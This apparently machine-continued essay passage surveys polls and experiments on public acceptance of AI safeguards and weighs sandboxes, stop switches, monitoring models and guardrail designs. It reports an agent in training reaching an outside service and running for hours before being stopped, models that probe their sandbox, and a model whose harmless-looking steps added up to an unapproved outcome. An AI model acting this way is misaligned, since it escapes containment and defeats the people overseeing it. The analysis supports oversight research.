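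The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 per cent gave at least 6 out of 10 when asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", and almost half gave a 10. The question offered the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of a responsible entity, so respondents had little reason to think of an AI or a technical limit.

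A second question asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Managing an AI is different from overseeing it, since someone might trust a company to run an AI but want somebody else to check it. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues took this to mean that people had no opinion, although some of them may have distrusted every option. Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

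People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favour multinational partnerships. In a regression that also accounted for age, sex, income and views on competition with China, each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 per cent. It raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12 per cent and lowered those of choosing private firms by about 9 per cent.

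Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans from 29 January to 4 February 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86 per cent thought trust and verification were important even when the question mentioned a drawback, such as slower innovation. On AI governance, 71 per cent said they trusted independent experts, 61 per cent tech companies, 51 per cent federal agencies and 37 per cent elected officials.

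Other polls give a different impression of how people see tech companies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent company-led ones. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. These results don't necessarily conflict with Fathom's, because Fathom's respondents could trust several groups at once, while the other two polls made people choose. People can also trust a company to some extent without wanting it in charge.

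Poll results are more consistent on testing. Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. But independent experts could approve either a sandbox or a supervising AI, so a company couldn't choose between the two based on even a firm public preference for independent experts.

### Human oversight and the off switch

Polls about human control bear more directly on the hypothesis. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Respondents rated their concern about several issues, including "Loss of human oversight in AI use". Thirty-one per cent were extremely concerned, 27 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, for a headline total of 85 per cent. Ten per cent were not at all concerned, and the rest were unfamiliar with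 the topic.

The headline figure includes mild as well as strong concern. The scale offered three levels of concern and only one option for being unconcerned, and the word "loss" already sounds bad. Even so, about 58 per cent were at least very concerned.

This concern could count against a supervising AI if people imagine it replacing a human reviewer. It could equally count against a sandbox, which blocks connections without a human checking each one. People might not see the sandbox as a loss of human oversight, because humans chose its boundaries, but Verasight didn't ask what respondents had in mind.

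The AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch is the nearest thing to a poll on a fixed safeguard. Eighty-six per cent of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. The question didn't specify how the switch would work. The institute lists several possibilities, including controls on specialised computing hardware, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre.

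Three voters could therefore agree with the statement while imagining different things. One might picture an engineer pulling a plug. Another might picture a circuit that trips automatically when an AI exceeds a limit, and a third might picture a second AI that watches the first and shuts it down. All three would count towards the 86 per cent, although the second voter wants rule-based oversight and the third wants agentic oversight.

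When people support an off switch for AI, they probably picture a human engineer holding it. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, asked about mechanisms that let "human operators" promptly shut powerful AI down, and 83 per cent agreed. Support was about as high in the poll that didn't specify who would shut the AI down, as we would expect if people assume it would be a human unless told otherwise. This is weak evidence, because the two polls used different answer scales and samples.

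### Tools that assist and systems that decide

Some polls contrast AI as a tool with AI that acts independently. *AI Principles* asked likely voters to choose between keeping AI under human control, with a dependable off switch, and letting it "run with more independence because speed and scale matter". Seventy-seven per cent chose human control and 11 per cent chose more independence.

But each statement also contained several other ideas. The first included a requirement that companies be honest about what their AI can do, which hardly anyone would oppose. The second included criticism of mandatory human oversight and the claim that hard control rules block useful systems. The result doesn't show whether people chose the first statement for its honesty requirement, its off switch or its limits on independence.

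The Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, distinguishes more clearly between AI that decides and AI that assists. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For hiring, 34 per cent would let AI assist but not make the final decision, compared with 26 per cent for parole. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent didn't want AI used at all.

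An earlier Swiss study used a finer scale. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about as many in summer 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents chose who they preferred to make decisions: humans alone, humans with AI assistance, AI with possible human intervention, or AI alone. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18 to 26 per cent between the two surveys.

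These polls are consistent with Bigman and Gray's finding that people will let a machine advise but rarely let it decide. They don't show whether people would mind a fixed rule less. For example, a bank could refuse every loan above a certain multiple of the applicant's income, so that a rule determined the outcome with no AI or human involved. Neither survey offered an option like this. A sandbox is also hard to place on the Swiss scale, because no human intervenes when it blocks something, yet many people wouldn't say an AI had made a decision.

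### Handing government work to an AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a factorial survey, an experiment that describes a case and randomly varies its features. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Everyone read three descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail, one for each topic.

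Each description came in five versions. In the first, humans do the work, slowly and somewhat inconsistently. In the second, an AI does much of it faster and more consistently. The other three repeat the second version and each add a problem that Wuttke and colleagues took from principal-agent theory.

Political scientists and economists use principal-agent theory to study delegation. A principal, such as a government, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor, that often knows more about the work. In this theory, an agent is anything that acts on another's behalf, whether or not it has a mind. Wuttke and colleagues apply the theory to AI while saying that AI has no intentions.

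The principal can lose control in three ways. It may be unable to tell how the agent reaches its decisions (a lack of assessability). It may rely on the agent so heavily that it can't take the task back (dependency). Or people may have no practical way to challenge a bad decision (a lack of contestability). The theory predicts that people who notice any of these problems will feel less in control and trust the government less, even if they know the AI saves time and money.

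After each description, participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate two statements about trust in government and two about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
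| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The results match the predictions. Reading about the benefits alone raised trust by half a point but made people feel slightly less in control. Adding any of the three problems lowered trust by about a point compared with the benefits alone, and increased the sense of lost control by about 0.9. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a problem then wanted the government to use less AI.

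The effect on trust is less consistent than these averages suggest. In the welfare case, trust was not reliably lower after reading about dependency (p = 0.06) or poor contestability (p = 0.11) than when humans did the work. The feeling of lost control rose clearly in all three cases.

The descriptions of the problems were also alarming. In the tax version of dependency, the government has laid off its auditors and is "at the mercy of the AI system". A milder description would probably have had a smaller effect. The version with human officials wasn't neutral either, since it dwelt on delays and mistakes. For bail, it mentioned judges' biases, and reminding people of human bias may itself make them more favourable to AI.

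The tax and welfare versions of poor contestability come close to AI checking AI, because an AI also carries out the first review when somebody objects to a decision. The bail version has no such review. If people found this arrangement especially objectionable, poor contestability should have had a worse effect in tax and welfare than in bail, relative to the other problems. There is only a faint sign of this. Poor contestability raised the feeling of lost control by 0.06 less than dependency did in tax and welfare, and by 0.19 less in bail. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The review was also only one part of a long description of a failing bureaucracy.

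Principal-agent theory gives some reasons to prefer a sandbox to a supervising AI. A sandbox is easy to assess because a company can read its list of permitted servers, and the staff who wrote the list can rewrite it. A supervising AI is harder to assess, and a company that relied on one for years might lose the people who could do the AI's job. But the AI's decisions may be easier to contest, because it can at least consider an objection.

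None of these reasons depends on how much mind people see in the safeguard. A trained classifier pursues no goals, but it can be as hard to assess as a supervising AI. If people object to opacity, they should dislike both, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they will accept the classifier more readily if they see less agency in it. Wuttke and colleagues didn't measure perceived agency, so we can't use their results to distinguish between the two explanations.

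People felt less in control even when the AI did only simple tasks. In the tax version that mentions only benefits, the AI checks for missing fields and implausible numbers, much as an ordinary filter does, yet this version still raised the feeling of lost control by 0.35. The version with human officials also used computer algorithms for simple checks, but a person then went through every return. People may therefore care more about whether a human still looks at their case than about how sophisticated the machine is.

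### The question that nobody seems to have asked

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the most ambitious recent survey of preferences on AI regulation, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In its conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The same design could be used to compare agentic and rule-based AI oversight, but these proposals did not include that choice.

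Because the features vary independently, comparing how often people choose proposals with and without a feature gives an estimate of how much it matters. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable favoured safety more strongly.

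Lundgren and Tallberg didn't include a feature for how a safeguard works, such as a supervising AI or a fixed limit, and none of the polls covered this either. The closest was Fathom's question about child safety. Fathom reports that the public was split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continuous monitoring. A check before launch is a bit like a fixed barrier, and monitoring is part of what a supervising AI does. But humans could do either, and the choice was also about how quickly products should reach children.

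General support for oversight can't fill this gap, partly because few people have knowingly dealt with either kind of safeguard. Using a chatbot doesn't teach people what checks its answers. In the Rutgers survey, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 per cent right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users got 49 per cent right, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. Most people asked about sandboxes or about AIs that supervise other AIs would form their opinion while reading the question.

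Wording easily sways opinions like this. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that in Fathom's survey, support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 per cent when it would require the US to give up some control. A poll on safeguards could produce similar swings by mentioning that a supervising AI might misjudge a harmless command, or that a sandbox can't make exceptions in an emergency.

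Support for a policy depends just as much on the alternative people are offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent would ban local data centres if the only other choice was data centres with no rules for their AI. When the other choice was data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. People would probably want almost any safeguard if the alternative were none. A poll could find that 80 per cent prefer a sandbox to no safeguard, and that 80 per cent prefer a supervising AI to no safeguard, without showing which of the two people would choose.

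Even a direct question about policy might miss an effect of perceived agency, since describing Corion as autonomous left support for bans unchanged.

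## What follows for the design of oversight systems?

Companies must choose safeguards without knowing which kind people would prefer, and large AI developers already use several kinds together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of safeguards: training models to behave as intended, sandboxing them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what the models do. Some are fixed mechanisms, while others depend on AI that makes judgements.

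### A stop switch and models that test the sandbox

The simplest mechanism is a central switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. In the process described by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To pause a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to the switch, which is also called Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the servers that run the model check its permission and reject the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions briefly. If Control Room fails, the servers reject every request it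 covers until it works again.

OpenAI also uses AI in a far more agentic way. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary of the November document, reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually test whether the research sandbox holds. This work takes planning and initiative, because a fixed rule can't search for a weakness that nobody has thought of. A stop switch, by contrast, should do the same thing every time, regardless of any arguments the stopped model might produce. One organisation can therefore need both kinds of AI safety system for different jobs.

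The two also affect people differently. The testing models work on the sandbox and don't block anyone's commands, so a company can probably use them without provoking much resentment, though some staff may find it unsettling that models practise getting out. Control Room does stop people's work. Its switch is mechanical, but a colleague or the monitoring model decides when to use it, so a researcher whose job suddenly ends may direct any anger at whichever of them decided.

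An incident in September 2026 shows why the switch still matters. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The monitoring had worked and a person was paying attention, so better judgement or a more alert human wouldn't have solved the problem. Control Room builds the stop into the servers, so stopping a run no longer depends on whether each researcher's own program includes a way to do it.

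This suggests that in other systems, the safeguard should stop the job first and a person should then decide whether to restart it. A needless pause in a training run wastes some computing time, while the harm from stopping too late may be impossible to undo. This reasoning doesn't apply everywhere. If an AI were managing the ventilation of an operating theatre, stopping it could be the most dangerous thing to do, so the designers would have to provide a safe state for it to fall back to.

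### A guardrail without goals

The monitoring model might not need to be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it could only answer questions, and its designers would train it to give the correct probability instead of an answer that leads to a preferred result. It would also keep no memory between questions.

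As a guardrail, the system would check each action that another AI proposes. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action would violate the rule, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. It would average over all plausible explanations of the situation, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder of old files, and the threshold is 1 per cent. The numbers here are invented:

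| Possible situation | Probability that it is true | Probability of harm if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of all the files exist elsewhere | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some of the files are the only copies | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| A running project still needs the files | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to 0.0349, a risk of about 3.5 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely situation would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and allow it. Suppose a backup record changes the three probabilities in the first column to 0.995, 0.004 and 0.001. The risk then falls to about 0.27 per cent, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

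The threshold should depend on what is at stake. If p is the probability of harm, blocking makes sense when the expected harm from allowing the action exceeds the expected cost of blocking it needlessly:

p × cost of harm > (1 − p) × cost of a needless block

The threshold is roughly 1 per cent if the harm would be about 100 times as bad as a needless block, and about one in a million if it would be a million times as bad.

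A risk threshold that looks strict for one action can be lax for an agent that takes thousands. If every action carried a risk of just under 1 per cent and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm in 100 actions would be about 63 per cent. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 actions to 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.001 per cent per action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports a simulation of 10,000 runs in which a guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every death when the threshold was low, but deaths were frequent when it was higher. At a threshold of 10 per cent, deaths were common even with a guardrail that knew the true risks.

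Designers can be more cautious by using the highest estimate from any plausible explanation instead of the average. In the deletion example, that would raise the estimated risk from 3.5 to 90 per cent if the third situation counted as plausible. The simulation also tested a guardrail of this kind, which tended to overestimate the risk. That helps with protection, but users would face more needless blocks.

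Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail without goals for safety reasons, because an overseer with goals of its own might deceive people or try to preserve itself. Their argument could be right even if the public disliked such a guardrail.

People might well see a mind in a Scientist AI guardrail. Bengio and colleagues want it to be at least as capable as the AI it checks and to explain its answers in terms people can follow. Users would see it assess the situation, give reasons and reverse its verdict when the evidence changes. In the terms used earlier, it is non-agentic but discretionary, like a trained classifier, and its behaviour is hard to predict from outside. If the hypothesis is right, a Scientist AI could therefore be less welcome than a fixed limit, even if it keeps its safety benefits.

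### Oversight that needs initiative

A system that only answers questions may also be less safe, because it may miss problems that an active overseer would find. OpenAI describes a long-running model whose individual steps could each look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, which a fixed check on individual commands can't do.

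A Scientist AI could do part of it. It could estimate how likely the whole sequence is to end in harm, as well as whether the next step is dangerous. But the answer depends on what information the guardrail has, and a check on one request at a time covers only that request. An active overseer could notice a missing record, look for it, and follow up whatever it found. OpenAI already combines AI agents with human reviewers to investigate misuse after a model's release because, as 日本時事新聞 explains, such investigations can gather information across several accounts.

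Bengio and colleagues concede that more research is needed to establish whether their guardrail could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals, and that the world may eventually need a safe agentic AI to defend itself against a dangerous one. They also point out that a Scientist AI becomes part of an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. An overseer that plans its own investigations would be close to being such an agent.

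One compromise is to separate investigating from blocking. An agentic AI could collect evidence and report suspicions, and a non-agentic guardrail or a person could decide whether to stop anything. The AI could then take initiative in investigating but couldn't shut down somebody's work on its own. People might also accept this arrangement more readily, since participants in Raveendhran and Fast's badge experiment preferred an algorithm to a person when the company still made the decisions. But an AI that searches through a developer's records would raise the same privacy concerns whether or not it could block anything. Separating the two roles also takes more time, so it suits slow investigations better than emergencies.

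### Why adjustability suits forecasts better than limits

The best-known way to make people more willing to use an algorithm is to let them change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model, and their pay depended on accuracy. They chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, so a little control seemed to be enough.

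Other remedies have helped too. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with a medium effect of 0.55 on Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest two approaches for future research to test: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

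Neither approach improves the algorithm. That may be harmless when the algorithm outperforms the people who are reluctant to use it, as in Dietvorst's experiments, but the same techniques could persuade people to accept a safeguard that doesn't work. Higher acceptance is therefore a poor measure of success unless someone also measures how much protection the safeguard provides.

A more direct problem with adjustability is that it can weaken the safeguard itself. A person who moves a forecast by two points can make it at most two points worse. Some limits work the same way. If staff could raise the 500-dollar limit on the office's payment card by 10 per cent, each purchase would put at most another 50 dollars at risk. But a sandbox can't be adjusted slightly, because it either permits a connection or blocks it. A single wrong exception may expose everything the sandbox protects.

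A developer who can adjust a limit is also the person it restrains. Dietvorst's participants earned more if they made good adjustments, whereas a developer with a deadline gains from loosening the sandbox and may never suffer any resulting harm. Most developers using Claude Code had at some point loosened its permission checks. Laurin's work suggests that people also resist a limit more when they think it might be lifted, so an adjustable limit could be both weaker and more resented.

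Designers could still give users some control without loosening the limit. Users could make it stricter, choose when a restricted job runs, or decide which colleagues get the alerts. Where a range is safe, engineers could let users choose within it, as long as it would be acceptable for everyone to choose the loosest setting, since many people will. A narrow range might be enough, because the size of the adjustment mattered little in Dietvorst's experiments. But those participants were deciding whether to use a forecast, and nothing had just blocked their work. Users who want a looser limit may not be satisfied with the option to make it stricter.

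### Narrow limits and advance notice

A fixed limit is easiest to defend when it covers only actions that are seldom legitimate and hard to undo, such as deleting every backup or copying a company's unreleased AI model to an outside server. Most users will never run into such a limit, so its rigidity will rarely bother them. When it does block something, the reason is usually obvious.

A narrow limit doesn't cover every danger, because engineers can only prohibit what they have foreseen. A broader limit catches more dangers but also blocks more harmless work. Even a strict boundary may not be sufficient by itself. OpenAI concluded from an incident in July 2026 that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and it now monitors them in almost all uses inside and outside the company. Systems with narrow limits therefore still need a safeguard that makes judgements. The limits reserve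 that safeguard for cases where judgement is useful, and guarantee that its mistakes can't lead to the few outcomes that everyone agrees to rule out.

This division may also make the judging safeguard easier to accept. If a hard limit already prevents the worst outcomes, a classifier or supervising AI can be set to allow more risk in ordinary cases and interrupt people less. In the earlier formula, the limit makes the remaining harm less severe, which raises the sensible threshold for blocking.

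Telling people the rule in advance is the easiest of these measures, and it lets them plan around a limit. The evidence for advance notice is indirect but fairly consistent. Machines seem more likely to have minds when they are unpredictable, drivers consider visible speed cameras fairer than hidden ones, and people accept restrictions more easily when they know the restrictions are definite.

Whether notice weakens protection depends on the mechanism. A sandbox should hold even if everyone knows its boundaries, so a company loses little by disclosing them to its staff. A precise account of what triggers a classifier, however, would help people evade it. A company can publish what it prohibits, and why, without publishing how it detects violations. Users would then know what to avoid, although they couldn't predict every block. The notice also has to describe the system honestly, since a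 block that contradicts it will probably annoy people more than an unexplained one.

### Appeals to a person

A fixed limit applies regardless of circumstances, and people who feel that a system has judged them without context tend to resist it. The obvious remedy is to let people appeal to a human, which adds discretion without giving the sandbox any. A developer can ask for an immediate exception for one server and one evening, or ask the company to change the rule for everybody.

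Requests to change a rule are safer than requests for an exception because the limit stays in place while someone considers them, and the decision can take days and involve several people. They also help improve the limit, since engineers can use a list of blocked but harmless actions to see where it is too broad. But they don't help the developer who needs the package tonight. An exception would help her, but an appeal system that grants exceptions can undo the limit's protection.

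A reviewer might receive 1,000 requests for exceptions, of which 10 are dangerous. Approving everything would be the right decision 99 per cent of the time and would please every applicant. In Anthropic's trial, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command. A reviewer who did no better would stop one or two of the 10 dangerous requests. The testers were approving an agent's commands, not hearing appeals, and an experienced reviewer should do better. Still, the example shows how a careless appeal process weakens a strong limit.

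Keeping limits narrow also helps by reducing the number of appeals. A company could occasionally add a dangerous test case to the queue, as Anthropic did in its trial, to check whether reviewers catch it. Exceptions should expire automatically, so that permission for one evening's download doesn't become permanent.

It is less clear how much appeals increase acceptance. Appeals that almost never succeed could even reduce it, because people would have spent effort on them. The police officers' accounts suggest that a hearing has some value even when it doesn't change the outcome, but nobody asked the drivers they fined.

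### Named people with the power to act

Both appeals and restarts leave the final decision with a person, which polls suggest most people want. But formal authority achieves little if that person can't tell what is going on.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call such oversight nominal. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. People who use an agent hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent turns their goal into a plan and then into actions. Errors can enter at either stage. In the laboratory, an agent could appear to finish a task although closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who saw only the result would have had no reason to object.

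Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide the last, through pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the rest. But a pause button doesn't help much if the overseer can't tell when to use it. Better agents don't necessarily solve the problem, since people become complacent about a system that is nearly always right.

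The person in charge may then serve mainly to take the blame. Passi and Singh call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is a particular danger if a company appoints human overseers because the public likes the idea. Such an arrangement could be widely accepted but protect people poorly, and they would find this out only after something had gone wrong.

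In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants who work with AI. They found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, while AI agents need continuous supervision by people who understand both the rules and the daily operations. If a benefits office approves an agent in January, by June the agent may have access to new databases and be handling cases that no one had considered. The compliance unit won't review it again until the approval expires, though the official who signed the approval remains formally responsible for the agent.

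Schmitz and colleagues don't compare human oversight with a fixed limit, but their findings imply that the limit has a practical advantage. A spending cap applies consistently over time, whether or not anyone is watching. It can go out of date, but fatigue and staff changes don't affect it. Human discretion needs continuous attention, so organisations should reserve it for decisions that require it.

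For those decisions, Passi and Singh recommend giving responsibility only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to use it. Naming these people also helps those under oversight, because a blocked developer then knows whom to ask and has less reason to suspect that someone anonymous has singled her out. The experiments on control suggest that people resent a restriction less when it comes from a third party than when it comes from an employer who seems to distrust them. It may therefore be better to name a safety team outside the developer's line of management than her manager, who also decides on her promotion.

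For the developer who needs a package late at night, this might mean an on-call engineer who can see what the sandbox blocked and why, opens one connection for one hour, and records the reason. The engineer doesn't need to see the developer's three hours of confused attempts. The company has to pay someone to be awake and give that person the authority to refuse. If it won't, the honest alternative is to tell developers that nobody will grant exceptions until morning.

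## How should oversight systems be explained to the public?

Few people can inspect the safeguards they live under, so most of what they know about them comes from the operator. An operator could call the same supervising AI an "AI guardian", an "automated system" or "security infrastructure". If people accept a safeguard more readily when they see less agency in it, they should most readily accept one called "security infrastructure", whatever the system does. Experiments on wording support this prediction only inconsistently. Operators may still believe it, which would create an ethical problem if they are right.

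### Ten names for the same kind of system

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, most of them in the UK, one of ten terms that researchers use for decision-making systems, with no further description. Eight questions measured how human-like participants thought the system was, such as whether it has intentions, desires or a mind of its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, "artificial intelligence" scored highest at 2.39 and "computer" lowest at 1.65. A dull technical name evidently doesn't guarantee that people see less of a mind, since "decision support system" scored 2.33. Few participants were familiar with that term, though, so they may have been guessing.

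In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one scenario, a system evaluated his performance from the content and tone of his customer calls. In the other, a system told him which part of a machine to check. Within each scenario, Langer and colleagues changed only the system's name, and every version said that the system made decisions without human intervention.

| Name | Human-likeness in the first experiment (1 to 5) | Trust when it evaluates Chris (1 to 7) | Trust when it assigns his work (1 to 7) |
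|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Human manager | Not included | 4.61 | 5.38 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than the "artificial intelligence", a Cohen's d of about 1. Neither human-likeness nor perceived competence explains this difference. "Computer program" seemed the least human-like of the six terms but did hardly better than "artificial intelligence", and people in the first experiment thought the statistical model the least capable of the ten terms. When the system assigned work, the statistical model came last. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people reacted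 worst to AI labelled as a robot, yet "robot" did about as well as "algorithm" when the system evaluated Chris.

The task affected trust more than the system's name did. Trust in the system called "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher when it assigned work than when it evaluated a person, twice the largest difference between names. A supervising AI that reviews what developers do has a task closer to evaluation, where the system was rated lower than a human manager under every name.

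Langer and colleagues think a system's name matters most when people know little else about it. They suggest that telling people the system was right in, say, 95 per cent of tests might weaken the name's effect, but they didn't test this.

### Machines, tools and companions

A longer description might have more effect than a name. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos about large language models, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. One explained how the models work as machines, one explained what they are useful for as tools, and one explained how they could be companions. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one video or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

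The companion video raised the average for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It also raised the average for a second set of capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. Chen and colleagues call this set emotional, but it includes having intentions and free will, which are close to agency. The machine and tool videos had no measurable effect on perceived mind. People who watched no video already attributed a fair amount of cognitive ability to language models, so the machine video could have lowered the ratings. Wording may increase perceived mind more easily than it reduces it, in which case calling a supervising AI "infrastructure" would have less effect than its operator hoped.

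Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people, who also answered factual questions with a language model's help. The companion video had the same effect on perceived mind, but participants gave the same answer as the model 74 to 77 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. The only difference was that people who had watched the machine video followed the model's self-contradictory responses 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all participants. A mechanical description may therefore help people notice a system's mistakes, which is a good reason to use one even if it doesn't increase acceptance.

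Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions of products affect trust. They wrote two versions of the advertising for 16 fictional products, one in human-like language and one in plain language. The 954 participants each saw eight pairs of similar products, with one product in each pair advertised in each style, and chose the one they would trust for their own use. They chose the product with the human-like text 51 per cent of the time, which was not distinguishable from an even split.

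The average may hide differences between products. Language suggesting that a product monitors or chooses on its own slightly helped recommendation systems and personal assistants, but when people chose between two drones, they picked the one described this way only 43 per cent of the time. Perhaps people like initiative in an assistant but dislike it in something that watches from above. With 32 pairwise comparisons, though, a few would look significant by chance, and the drone result disappeared when people were asked which product would work better for its users.

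Statements about what a system does can affect perceived agency far more than names do, as the descriptions of Corion in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* showed. Operators can therefore tell people plainly whether a system pursues goals and expect them to understand.

### Reminding people of human bias

An operator can also change how people see an AI without describing the AI. Stoeckel, Lyons, Ujhelyi and Kovacs surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the UK. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* (2026), they asked how likely respondents thought they were to face discrimination if they applied for a public-sector job. Respondents answered once for selection by an AI and once for selection by human recruiters, in random order.

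The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (2026) reports that people who had first thought about bias in human recruiters were less worried about bias in AI, while those who had first thought about AI were more worried about human recruiters. It does not give the size of these effects.

Stoeckel attributes the two results to people judging each decision-maker against the other, but there may be a simpler explanation. Together, the results mean that people who answered about AI first were more worried about both AI and recruiters. If people generally worry more about AI than about recruiters, those who start with AI give a high first answer and may keep their second answer close to it.

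Either way, nobody learned anything about an AI between the two questions. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 8 of every 100 qualified women. An applicant who has just been thinking about prejudiced recruiters may worry less about the system, but its error rate is the same. Comparing the system with recruiters would be informative if the comparison included figures, for example that the recruiters had wrongly rejected 15 of every 100. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

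The same tactic would work for a safeguard. A notice that begins by describing tired and biased human reviewers would probably make a supervising AI look better. It would probably make a sandbox look better too, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two.

### What "infrastructure" leaves out

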